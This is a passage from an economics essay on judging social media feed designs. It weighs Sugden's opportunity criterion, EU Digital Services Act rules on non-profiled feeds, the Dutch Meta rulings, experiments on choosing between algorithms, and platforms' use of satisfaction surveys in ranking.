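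Sugden also criticizes the theory for treating play as the ideal. In a 1971 experiment, Deci had students solve puzzles in three sessions and paid some of them in the second. In the third, those students spent less time on the puzzles than the ones he had never paid. Sugden argues that Deci and Ryan came to treat activities that people do purely for interest or fun as the model of self-determination, which undervalues the satisfaction of being useful to others. That model is also awkward for critics of feeds, because someone who watches clips for fun would seem to fit it better than someone who reads a long article for work.

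### Comparing sets that do not nest

Bernheim suspects that Sugden's criterion will rank as few options as P∗ often does. Sugden replies that P∗ fails to rank options when a person's choices conflict, whereas his own criterion doesn't refer to anyone's actual choices. He is correct, but his criterion still can't rank any two orderings of a feed, because neither ordering's opportunity set contains the other's.

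Bernheim also objects that the strong criterion only sorts economies into those that meet it and those that don't. Sugden accepts this and sketches an extension. For each group of people, we collect all the feasible trades that are either open to the members or dominated for one of them. Opportunity increases if these collections grow. If two economies with different prices remove the barriers between them and reach a common equilibrium, opportunity increases in this sense, even though the price changes shrink some people's individual opportunity sets. The extension could support opening a platform to outside suppliers even if some users lost options, but it gives a designer no way to choose between two orders of the same list.

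Crettez (2022), in *On Sugden's normative economics and the comparison of non-nested opportunity sets*, offers a different test. A reform is admissible if it lets people keep the choices they made before and the new arrangement meets the strong criterion. Crettez argues that the reform doesn't need to preserve options people had and didn't take, because people should take responsibility for not taking them.

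His main application is free trade. Suppose a buyer gets two units of a good from a domestic seller at $3 each, and opening the border raises the price to $4. If the seller transfers $2 to the buyer, both can repeat the original deal, with the buyer paying $6 overall and the seller receiving $6. Such transfers always balance within the country, because before the border opened, every unit bought there was sold by someone else in the country.

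A free feed has no clear equivalent of the strong criterion, but a platform could use the part of the test about keeping earlier choices. Suppose the app shows the old order (clip, outrage post, update, article) in all three settings. The user takes the clip from first place in the evening, the update from third place in the morning, and the article from fourth place when queuing a day ahead. A new order keeps all three choices at least as easy to reach if the clip stays first and the update is no lower than third. Four of the 24 possible orders qualify, including the old one. Another (clip, update, article, outrage post) moves the outrage post, the only item the user never chose, to the bottom.

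So the test permits a sensible change that Sugden's individual criterion can't rank. A platform could apply the test using its logs, but items come and go so quickly that the platform would have to protect kinds of items rather than particular ones.

The drawback is that the result depends on the feed's starting order. If the app had originally shown the article first, then the update, the clip and the outrage post, the same three choices would rule out every other order. If one platform started with the clip on top and another started with the article on top, neither could ever move the other's top item into first place, even if both had the same user.

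## Giving users a choice of algorithm

Sugden's opportunity criterion can't rank two orders of the same items, but it favors letting users switch between them. EU law already makes the largest platforms offer such a switch. A recent experiment tested whether people given this choice pick the algorithm that serves them better.

### The duty to offer a feed without profiling

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to provide "at least one option for each of their recommender systems" that is "not based on profiling" (reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). The EU's data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their interests. EDRi (2026), a network of digital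 rights groups, explains in a complaint about YouTube that without profiling, neither the content a user sees nor its order may depend on automated analysis of data such as their online behavior. A list with the newest posts first qualifies, as does a list of whatever is most popular in the country.

Article 27 requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. The law firm Freshfields notes that platforms don't have to list every parameter or disclose how they weight each one. The article also requires platforms with several ranking options to let users select and change their preferred one at any time, through a control that is "directly and easily accessible" where the ranked items appear.

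Christel Schaldemose led the European Parliament's work on the law. According to *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems*, a summary of reporting by Luca Bertuzzi, she proposed that platforms personalize feeds only for users who opt in. That proposal failed, and the final law only requires platforms to offer an alternative to personalized feeds.

Meta's chronological feed was hard to use at first. DutchNews.nl (2025) reported that Facebook and Instagram both hid the feed and didn't let users make it the default. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, quoted in BetaNews' *Meta could be forced to make massive changes to timelines*, said that the option was behind a logo and that people who chose it lost direct access to features such as messages.

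Regulators don't seem to know how many people switch to a feed without profiling. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, reports that in August 2025 the European Commission advertised for contractors to help it find out, among other things, how often users do this. Fabbri still considers it an open question whether people will use the control. A low figure would be hard to interpret, because users who stay with the profiled feed may like it or may never have found the other one.

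### Bits of Freedom against Meta

Bits of Freedom sued Meta in September 2025, shortly before the Dutch parliamentary elections. Facebook and Instagram returned people to the profiled feed whenever they restarted the app or moved to another section, even after they had chosen another feed. The main question was whether Meta had to preserve that choice.

On 2 October, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that this violated Articles 27 and 38. According to Fabbri, the court held that a user who moves between sections has not deliberately decided to undo an earlier choice. Making people choose again every time they open the app causes choice fatigue and infringes their autonomy, and the court found that it also breached the DSA's ban on manipulative design.

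The court ordered Meta to keep a Dutch user's choice of feed when they navigate or restart the app, and to make the feed without profiling directly and easily accessible wherever it wasn't already. Meta faced a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million. It had argued that the changes would take six to twelve months and that any order should lapse after the elections. A later ruling suspended enforcement until the end of the year. Meta says it made the changes on 6 January 2026, although about 4 percent of users would not see them until mid-March.

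In March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. The judges rejected a complaint that users wouldn't understand the small downward arrow that opens the menu of feeds on Instagram. The appeal settled less than it might have, because Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the law and said it would contest the finding in separate proceedings. The judges also did not decide whether Meta may remove functions from the alternative feed, because Bits of Freedom had made no formal claim about that.

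Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review how the lower courts applied the law but won't reassess the facts. According to PYMNTS, Meta maintains that the issue belongs with the European Commission, not national courts. In late August, with the appeal pending, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported that Meta appeared to be following all the orders, though the two sides still disagreed about whether it had complied on time. The orders apply only in the Netherlands. Fabbri thinks a win for Bits of Freedom could set a precedent across the EU, while a win for Meta might bring back the old design for Dutch users.

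Checking compliance was laborious. Bits of Freedom found that Meta was releasing the changes in phases and showing different groups different versions of the interface, so its testers often couldn't tell whether they were seeing a violation, a bug or an A/B test. If Meta randomly chose the 4 percent who waited for the changes, it could also use the phased release to measure how much a lasting choice matters, by comparing how often they and everyone else used the feed without profiling.

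### What a lasting choice adds

Suppose that switching feeds takes two taps and that someone opens the app ten times a day, starting on the profiled feed. The table shows how many taps different plans require.

| What the user wants over ten visits | App resets each time | Choice lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Profiled feed every time | 0 | 0 |
| Chronological feed every time | 20 | 2 |
| Chronological feed on the first visit only | 2 | 4 |
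| Chronological and profiled feeds alternately | 10 | 20 |

A lasting choice helps people who always want the chronological feed but is slightly worse for people who want it only occasionally. If effort counts as part of an option, neither design gives the user everything the other does, so Sugden's criterion can't rank them. A menu that offered both "for this visit" and "until I change it" would do at least as well as either design on every row.

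Sugden's account of the responsible person, who regards both earlier and later decisions as their own, provides a better argument for the Dutch ruling. Suppose a user picks the chronological feed at lunch and finds the profiled one at eleven that night. A responsible person who had switched back would accept that as a change of mind, but here the app switched back, so the user made no later decision to accept.

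The reset also corrupts the evidence that other standards use. If the platform records the late session as a choice of the profiled feed, its log will contain a choice reversal that the user never made. The log of the four-item user's evenings could contain many such reversals, and P∗ would then leave the two feeds unranked.

The court only had to believe that Meta should follow a user's latest instruction, which the user can still change at night. It didn't have to believe that people choose more wisely at lunch, so Bernheim and Rangel's objection to relying on choices between choices doesn't count against the ruling.

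### What the law leaves to the platform

Article 38 requires a second feed, and the Dutch courts have added that users must be able to find it and stay on it. The platform still chooses the default feed and decides almost everything about the alternative.

Suppose the four items in the example were posted today in this order: article, friend's update, clip, outrage post. A newest-first feed would show the outrage post at the top and the article at the bottom. Offering this feed satisfies Article 38, but a user who wants to see the article or the friend's update first gains little from it. The law doesn't require a third option, or that the second be any good. Sugden's test is whether a person might conceivably want to choose an option. A date-ordered feed of friends' posts easily passes, while a random selection of strangers' videos would barely pass.

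Platforms can also make the alternative less attractive by attaching a drawback to it. If people who switch lose direct access to their messages, their options are the profiled feed with direct access and the chronological feed without it. Adding a chronological feed with direct access would be a clear gain in opportunity, since both existing options would remain, but neither Dutch ruling requires it.

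The European Commission took a similar approach in the Digital Fairness Act, which it proposed on 11 November 2026. For features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, the proposal mostly requires companies to provide an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, writes that the Commission considered but rejected having such features off by default, partly out of concern for business models and consumers' experience. Of the consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design, 58 percent wanted the features to be opt-in. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at EDRi, fears a repeat of cookie banners, where inconvenient controls wore people out and their irritation became an argument against the privacy rules themselves. The proposal is not yet law, and EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that neither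 Parliament nor the member states' governments had taken a position when the post appeared.

### Feeds from other suppliers

Some platforms offer a choice without being legally required to. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, observes that the social network Bluesky in effect offers several recommender systems, because its users can subscribe to different feeds. People outside the company can build these feeds. This choice goes well beyond what Article 38 requires, since a user who dislikes both the standard feed and the chronological one can look for a third or make one.

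Bluesky also comes closer to the market Sugden has in mind, because it lets outsiders access its catalogue and supply rankings that the company doesn't. The number of subscriptions would be a poor measure of how much people use their freedom to choose, since someone can subscribe to twenty feeds and read only one.

The idea is older than social media feeds. Schleef traces it to a 1997 article in which Paul Resnick and Hal Varian imagined online shops and recommender systems as separate businesses, so that customers could take their preferred recommender from shop to shop. In 2020, Francis Fukuyama and colleagues revived it under the name "middleware", meaning third-party software that sits between a platform and its users.

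### An experiment on choosing between algorithms

Schleef tested whether people can judge recommenders well enough to benefit from such a choice. In July 2024, 296 Americans completed an online experiment in which they repeatedly chose a lottery from a ranked list. The analysis excludes 12 people whose answers implied extreme attitudes to risk, leaving 284. Every lottery paid $0, $5 or $10, with varying probabilities. Lotteries are useful here because an experimenter who knows someone's attitude to risk can calculate what each lottery is worth to that person.

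The calculation uses the certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed amount of money that a person considers exactly as good as a given lottery. For an even chance of $10 or nothing, someone who cares only about the average payout has a certainty equivalent of $5. It might be $3 for a cautious person and $7 for someone who enjoys risk.

Schleef asked participants for this amount at the start and used each answer to fit a utility function,

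*u*(*c*) = *c*^(1 − ω) / (1 − ω),

where *c* is the payout and ω measures aversion to risk. The certainty equivalent (CE) of any other lottery is then the sure amount whose utility equals the lottery's expected utility.

One algorithm ordered the lotteries by expected utility, which puts the best lottery for the participant first. The other imitated a platform that has to pay for what it recommends. It ranked each lottery by

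(CE/10)^(1 − ω) − (average payout)/10,

or the lottery's value to the participant minus its cost to the platform, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Here is how it would treat three lotteries for a cautious person with ω = 0.5, who values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $2.50.

| Lottery | Average payout | Certainty equivalent | Platform's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of $10 or $5 | $7.50 | $7.29 | 0.10 |
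| $5 for certain | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.21 |
| Even chance of $10 or nothing | $5.00 | $2.50 | 0.00 |

The first algorithm would keep the order in the table. The platform's algorithm puts the certain $5 on top, though this person values it $2.29 less than the best lottery. The platform's algorithm still takes the person's taste into account, since it ranks the certain $5 far above a gamble that costs the platform just as much. A feed that balances what users like against what advertisers pay for makes a similar compromise.

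Participants made ten choices with each algorithm, in random order. Each list showed the top ten of 20 lotteries. A colored label showed whether "Algorithm 1" or "Algorithm 2" had produced the list, but nobody told participants how either one worked.

Participants took the lottery at the top of the list 44.6 percent of the time when the algorithm served only them, and 21.3 percent of the time when it also served the platform. With the platform's algorithm, they went about two places further down the list. This suggests they noticed that its top recommendations were worse, but looking further down didn't fully make up for it. The lotteries they chose with the platform's algorithm paid $0.70 less on average and had a certainty equivalent $0.57 lower per round. They took about 18 seconds per choice with either algorithm.

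Schleef's regression lets the loss vary with people's attitudes to risk, and $0.57 is the estimate for someone who is risk-neutral. The estimated loss is about $0.21 for someone who values the 50% chance of $10 at $3, and about $0.50 for someone who values it at $7. The average loss across all participants was therefore probably somewhat below $0.57.

### What people paid for the better algorithm

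After these 20 rounds, participants received $1 that they could keep or spend on influencing which algorithm would make their last ten lists. If they spent nothing, the two algorithms were equally likely to be chosen. Each percentage point above 50% for one algorithm cost two cents, so spending the full dollar guaranteed that algorithm.

On average, they paid $0.14 for the algorithm that served their interests, enough to raise its chances from 50 to 57 percent. This average counts payments for the platform's algorithm as negative. Some people must have made such payments, because Schleef's test statistic implies a standard deviation of about $0.48, which is too large for an average of $0.14 if everyone paid between nothing and a dollar for the better algorithm.

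People's payments were only weakly related to what they stood to gain. Three factors together explain only about 3 percent of the variation in payments: a person's gain from the better algorithm, the time it saved them, and the order in which they had seen the two algorithms. The most cautious participants had little to gain and paid almost nothing. But the most risk-seeking group paid the most, close to $0.40, although people near the middle of the risk range had more to gain.

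These results are weaker evidence of poor judgment than they seem, because the way to earn the most money was to pay nothing. If the experiment's last part determined a participant's bonus, they received whatever remained of their dollar plus the outcome of one lottery from the last ten rounds. Spending the whole dollar raised the chance of getting the better algorithm by 50 percentage points. That pays off only if the better algorithm is worth more than $2 per round, and Schleef calculates that the difference between the two algorithms' top recommendations was smaller than that for everyone. For someone who gains $0.57 per round, paying $0.14 buys an expected benefit of

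0.07 × $0.57 ≈ $0.04.

So if all participants had understood both algorithms perfectly and cared only about money, they would all have paid nothing, and payments would have been unrelated to gains. A participant who noticed no difference between the algorithms would also have had no reason to pay, so the design can't distinguish the two cases. The payments do show that many participants weren't maximizing their earnings. They may have misjudged the stakes, or they may have found the platform's lists more tiring to use, which Schleef considers possible even though participants didn't take longer with them.

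A lower price would make a better test. At $0.20, certainty would be worth buying for anyone who gains more than $0.40 per round. Participants who are neutral about risk should then buy it, and those who lose only $0.21 under the platform's algorithm should not. A free choice would be closer still to Article 38, and the result would be the share of people who pick the algorithm that serves them.

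### Welfare and opportunity as tests of the choice

A welfarist, who judges an arrangement by how well off people end up, has reason to worry about these results despite the experiment's design. Letting people choose an algorithm improves their welfare only if they tend to choose the better one. That choice was fairly easy in the experiment, which had only two algorithms and lotteries that differed only in their probabilities. A real feed mixes thousands of subjects and may change its ranking every week. Schleef concludes that a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers, though platforms might profit from selling better recommendations. A welfarist who agrees would put more effort into what the algorithms optimize, for example through rules like the EU's ban on large platforms favoring their own products.

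But the welfarist has to know which algorithm is better. Schleef decides this by assuming that each person has one stable attitude to risk, which a single answer reveals. About 40 percent of the original participants were classified as risk-seeking. If some of them misunderstood the question, their estimated losses are wrong, although the $0.70 drop in average payout doesn't depend on how they answered it.

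There is no such benchmark for the user in the four-item example. If this user could choose between an algorithm trained on their evening clicks and one trained on what they queue a day ahead, a welfarist could call the choice a mistake only after adopting a standard that favors one of the settings. A welfarist therefore can't avoid choosing a standard by running an experiment like Schleef's.

In Sugden's view, people gain from having a second algorithm available, whether or not they use it well, so he need not treat the results as evidence against offering the choice. Someone who paid $0.14 for a benefit worth $0.04 bought something they wanted at a price they accepted, and those who didn't want it kept their dollar.

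Sugden could still criticize how the experiment presented the choice. A participant who wanted the algorithm that worked only for them had no power to ensure they got it, because the experiment labelled the algorithms only "1" and "2" and left participants to guess from 20 lists which was which. A label such as "ranked only by value to you" would have given them that power, and Schleef suggests studying how such information changes people's choices. Sugden might also object to the price. The only seller charged everyone more than the better lists were worth in money, and competitors would have an incentive to undercut that price if those lists were cheap to produce.

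Both views support clear labels and a low price, but neither settles which algorithm people should get if they don't choose. Schleef's slider had no default position, and people who paid nothing got an algorithm at random. An app usually opens on the same feed for everyone, and people who never use the menu stay on it. Sugden's criterion can't rank the possible defaults, and a welfarist would have to measure how each one affects the people who stay on it.

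## Asking users whether a feed makes them better off

A welfarist who wants to know which default feed serves users better could ask them. A stated preference is what a person says, when asked, about whether they want or value something. Platforms can ask about a single post, a whole evening or a setting such as autoplay. A welfarist can therefore use the answers to compare a feed that has autoplay with one that doesn't, which neither P∗ nor Sugden's criterion can do when every choice counts. But a user's answers can conflict just as their choices do, and someone then has to decide which answer to follow.

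### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein hold that a nudge should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) explains that the goal is welfare and that people's own judgments are a good but imperfect test of it. He means the standard to limit what a well-meaning designer may do, not to answer the charge of paternalism, since he and Thaler accept a mild form of it. His model is a GPS device, which has better information about the route than the driver does but lets the driver choose the destination.

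The standard is easy to apply when people already have a clear goal. Sunstein's example is Luke, who sometimes forgets his heart medication and is glad that his doctor sends him reminders. The standard also works for people who admit to a self-control problem, such as Joan, a student who wants to drink less and succeeds after her university tells her how little most students drink. Reminding a user about the article they queued yesterday would help someone like Luke, and a lock that closes the app at midnight would help someone like Joan.

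Mary is a harder case. She has no settled preference between health plans beforehand, and she comes to prefer whichever one someone enrolls her in, whether it is cheap and basic or expensive and generous.

The four-item user could be like Mary. Suppose a designer is choosing which item should open tomorrow evening's feed, and the article repeats one the user has already read. The answer depends on when the user judges and what they know.

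| When the user judges | What the user knows | Item judged best |
|---|---|---|
| A day ahead | Titles only | Article |
| A day ahead | That the article repeats an old one | Friend's update |
| In the evening, autoplay on | What each item contains | Clip |
| Next morning, after a feed that opened with the clip | How the evening went | Clip |
| Next morning, after a feed that opened with the update | How the evening went | Friend's update |

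The article, the update and the clip each come first on at least one reading, and P∗ left the same three items as optima. If the user would always be sorry to have opened with the outrage post, the standard rules it out. Sunstein makes this point about Gretchen, whose cafeteria moves the salads to the front. She starts eating salad and likes it, but if she hadn't liked it, the redesign would have failed the test. The standard therefore narrows the choice but doesn't always settle it. When it doesn't, Sunstein suggests investigating people's welfare directly or finding out what informed people pick when they have to choose actively.

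### Whose judgment, and when

In *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’* (2017), Sugden defends his earlier charge that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their standard. On the first, what counts is the judgment a person would make with full information and perfect self-control. This reading covers almost any case, but it relies on an inner rational agent rather than the person's actual judgment. On the second, what counts is the judgment of someone who admits to a self-control problem. Sugden accepts that this reading makes sense but doubts that such people are common.

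Sunstein tested that doubt by asking about 200 people online whether they had "any issue of self-control", and 70 percent said they did. Sugden replies that the question was very easy to agree with, since it covered every area of life and any issue, however small. It also began by telling people that many others believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge. He would rather count how many people use tools to restrain themselves. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online customers, people used a "panic button" to lock about 3,000 accounts a week, or 0.1 percent of customers. That would be at most 6 percent in a year, if nobody used it twice.

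However, take-up also depends on presentation. In Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment, most people offered time limits kept using them, but the researchers had walked participants through the settings.

Sugden's more serious objection concerns people like Mary. Sunstein describes a patient, Thomas, who agrees to an operation if his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, and refuses if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. He is content either way. Sugden points out that the doctor has changed the context of Thomas's judgment, but not necessarily his preference permanently. If Thomas reads a website with the opposite emphasis shortly before surgery, he may wish he had refused. His view of what makes him better off varies with the context, so the doctor can't use it to decide which context to create.

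A feed designer can also influence the answer by choosing when to survey users. A designer who wants to keep autoplay can ask in the middle of an episode, and one who wants to remove it can ask at breakfast. Either could truthfully report that users judge themselves better off with the designer's choice.

Sunstein concedes that the standard may not produce a unique answer here, but he maintains that most practical cases are like Luke's or Joan's. In *Voluntary Agreements* (2021), he adds that when people lack information or have behavioral biases, there is reason to help them, potentially even with mandates and bans. Sugden finds this kind of reply frustrating. He paraphrases it as the claim that people's errors and the harm are so obvious that nobody needs to define either. He thinks that even people's sense of what matters in life depends on context, and he cites Kahneman's maxim that nothing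 matters as much as it seems to while we are thinking about it. Surveys are exposed to this problem because a question makes people think about its topic, so asking about wasted time will make wasted time seem important.

Sunstein's argument is stronger for reminders, since few users who queued an article would object to being reminded of it, but Sugden's is stronger for defaults. Suppose a platform randomly turns autoplay on for half its users and off for the rest, and a month later 80 percent of each group prefer the setting they have had. Users' later judgments would then support either default for most users. The platform could instead give everyone two weeks of each setting before asking which they prefer, although the order might still affect the answers.

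### An audit of Twitter's ranking

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked people about the posts that Twitter, now X, had selected for them. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

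The researchers recruited 806 American adults through an online research platform in February 2023. All used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's personalized feed, covering the screen while it worked. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. This chronological feed already reflects people's decisions about whom to follow, so comparing the personalized feed with it shows what engagement ranking adds.

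Participants then saw both sets of tweets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they rated how happy, angry, sad or anxious the author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter. If they considered a tweet political, they rated its leaning and said whether its author was hostile to the other side and whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about each side.

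The table gives the difference in answers between the engagement feed and the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation of the answers for the chronological feed, a measure of how much those answers varied. Researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
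| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by readers, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by readers, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Authors' hostility to the other side | +0.24 |
| Readers' opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

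Overall, users wanted the tweets selected by engagement ranking slightly more than the newest ones. But they wanted its political tweets less, and those were the tweets in which it amplified anger most. Milli and colleagues note that, in Twitter's own tests, engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Its political selections therefore looked much better when judged by time spent than by users' answers.

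The emotional effects are harder to classify as gains or losses. The engagement feed left readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, on the theory that pleasant feelings bring people back. Someone can also be angry at a piece of news and glad to have read it, so the question about wanting similar tweets is better evidence of what people value. But even that question is about what people want to see in the future, not whether the tweet did them any good.

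Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The study also covered only a single point in time. Over time the algorithm influences whom people follow and what authors write, so the chronological feed may already have reflected some of its effects.

### Ranking by what people said they wanted

Milli and colleagues also constructed a hypothetical feed. For each person, they scored roughly 20 tweets, giving a tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, −1 if they didn't and 0 if they were indifferent, and kept the ten highest. Compared with those in the engagement feed, these tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness, and their readers' emotions differed in the same way. The tweets were also less partisan and hostile.

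However, the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell because the feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while the share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. In the four-item example, ranking by stated preference would probably remove the outrage post if it attacked the user's own party but might keep it if it attacked the other one. Such a ranking could therefore show people fewer opposing views than engagement ranking does.

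Milli and colleagues contrast this with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. People may favor their own political side more deliberately than their own race or religion, in which case asking them to reflect won't remove the political bias.

The rule for breaking ties affected the results. Tweets can receive only three possible scores, so many tie. If someone wants more tweets like 14 of the 20, for example, the rule picks ten of those 14 at random. When the researchers instead favored tied tweets without hostility to the other side, hostile content fell sharply and people's exposure to their own side did not increase. So a platform could reduce the side effect without overruling anyone's stated preference.

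The exercise shows the most that stated preferences could do with these 20 tweets, because the researchers already had everyone's answers, which a real platform would have to predict. But a real platform could choose from millions of tweets, perhaps including civil ones from the other side that users would welcome. Half of the tweets in the study were included because Twitter predicted that people would react to them.

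### Longer tests of whole feeds

Later experiments have followed people for weeks. One ran on Bluesky before and after the 2024 American election and compared three feeds, one ranked by engagement, one in date order, and one that ranked very frequent posters and toxic posts lower. The researchers analyzed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week (Northwestern University, 2026). Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* reports that engagement ranking amplified toxic posts and made people see politics as more polarized, while the third feed reduced divisive content and increased enjoyment. Northwestern's summary says only that enjoyment was preserved. Either way, a platform could apparently cut a good deal of hostility without making users enjoy the feed less.

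In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and made people's political opinions more conservative. This is a problem for judgments people make after using a feed, because a feed that can change someone's politics in seven weeks can presumably also change which political posts they say they want.

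Researchers can also ask users about their general values instead of individual posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared what X's For You feed amplified with the personal values its users stated. According to Stanford University (2026), the two were misaligned, and the feed drifted further from what people cared about as the algorithm became better at reading their behavior. Stated values may depend less than ratings on a user's mood at the time. But they are also less useful for deciding how to rank posts, since someone who values both loyalty and curiosity hasn't said whether a friend's update should go above an article.

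### Satisfaction surveys at YouTube and Facebook

Large platforms already use survey answers in ranking. YouTube explained in a 2021 post that it started with clicks, then added watch time in 2012 because people often click on videos that aren't what they wanted. It then concluded that some watch time is worth more than the rest. The post's author admits to staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language.

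YouTube asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, then asks why they chose a high or low rating. It counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives the video four or five stars. Someone who watches a 10-minute video they rate five stars and a 20-minute video they rate two has 30 minutes of watch time but only 10 minutes of valued watchtime.

Most viewers never rate most videos, so YouTube trains a model on the survey answers it has to predict how everyone else would respond. It keeps some answers out of the training data to check the predictions against. According to Social Media Today's *YouTube Provides New Overview of How Its Video Recommendation Systems Work*, the company sends millions of surveys a month. In its post, YouTube doesn't say how accurate the predictions are or how much they have improved viewers' ratings.

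YouTube doesn't decide what to recommend by satisfaction alone. It limits recommendations of videos claiming that the Earth is flat, even though some people would be very satisfied with them. When YouTube first began promoting videos by predicted satisfaction, Arab News reported concerns that this could trap people among like-minded opinions. The Twitter audit's results suggest that these concerns were reasonable.

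Facebook instead asks viewers how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes showing this survey in randomly chosen viewing sessions each day. The company collects thousands of answers a day and weights them to correct for who gets the survey and who responds. Meta then trains a small model on the answers to predict whether a video will match a viewer's interests. The model's inputs include the main ranking system's predictions, such as how likely the viewer is to like or share the video.

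Meta published figures for the new model and for the rules it had used before.

| Measure | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that were right (accuracy) | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Predicted matches that viewers confirmed (precision) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Actual matches that it found (recall) | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These numbers also reveal roughly how often videos matched people's interests. If *m* is the share of matches, the errors consist of the matches a method missed and the ones it wrongly predicted:

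1 − accuracy = *m* × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1/precision − 1)].

For the survey model, 0.285 = *m* × (0.339 + 0.385), so *m*, the share of actual matches, is about 39 percent. The old rules give the same figure. Always guessing "no match" would have been right about 61 percent of the time, slightly more often than the old rules, so Meta had been inferring interests very poorly without asking users. The survey model is clearly better, although more than a third of the matches it predicts are still wrong.

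Meta tested the change on more than 10 million users. High ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.8 percent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent.

The Chinese video company Kuaishou reported a similar result on a smaller scale. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-tap question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", that appears while the video plays. In a seven-day test on two parts of the platform, training on the answers raised the satisfaction measure by 0.5 to 0.9 percent and watch time by about 0.5 percent.

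In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the simplest check on engagement is whether changes that lengthen sessions also raise reported satisfaction. Changes at Facebook and Kuaishou did both, which is good evidence that these particular changes didn't work just by making videos harder to leave. But companies rarely launch or publicize changes that make people happier and reduce viewing time, so the results don't show what a platform would do if satisfaction and viewing time conflicted.

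The three companies also answer Sugden's question differently, and none argues for its answer. Kuaishou asks about satisfaction during the video, YouTube asks viewers to look back on it, and Facebook asks about interests, which an outrage post might match perfectly. All of them ask about one video at a time. A user could give each of thirty clips five stars and still wish they had stopped after the tenth, but YouTube would count all of that watch time as valued.

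### Why economists prefer choices

Economists who infer welfare from choices tend to distrust survey answers because the answers have no consequences for the respondent. A user who chooses the clip gives up time they could have spent on the article, while tapping "satisfied" takes almost no effort and has no effect they can see. Allcott and colleagues dealt with this by paying people for accurate predictions of their own phone use, but a platform can't reward accurate answers about satisfaction because it has nothing to check them against.

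A platform could tell users that their ratings will change tomorrow's feed, which would make a rating more like a choice. But users would make that choice on a survey screen, with its own wording and timing, and Bernheim and Rangel would give it no more authority than a choice made in the feed.

Ratings are also hard to compare between people. A strict viewer who gives three stars to videos they enjoy has no valued watchtime by YouTube's measure, while a generous one may have several hours a day. Random assignment helps, because strict and generous raters will be equally common in both halves of a large A/B test. It doesn't help when a platform must decide which of two users gains more from a change. Stars also don't show how much a person would give up for a better feed.

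Checking survey answers against behavior offers only limited reassurance. Li and colleagues found that people who said they were satisfied with a video also engaged with it more than they usually did, and took this as support for the survey. The finding does suggest that people aren't answering at random, but if answers and behavior agreed perfectly, there would be no reason to ask. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, a Google paper, gives the opposite reason for using surveys, which is that they can add information that engagement data lack. The useful answers are the ones that contradict the engagement data, so those data can't confirm them.

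Choices aren't a clean alternative, of course. The reason for asking the four-item user anything is that their choices conflict.

### Missing answers and respectable answers

Very few people answer. Li and colleagues report that Kuaishou shows its question on about 0.5 percent of video views and that users answer it less than 2 percent of the time, or less than once per 10,000 views.

A low response rate is a problem mainly because the people who respond aren't typical. Suppose 70 percent of viewers are satisfied, and the rest are annoyed and three times as likely to respond. If 1,000 viewers see the question, and 1 percent of the 700 satisfied viewers and 3 percent of the 300 annoyed ones answer, the platform receives seven positive answers and nine negative ones. It concludes that 44 percent of viewers are satisfied.

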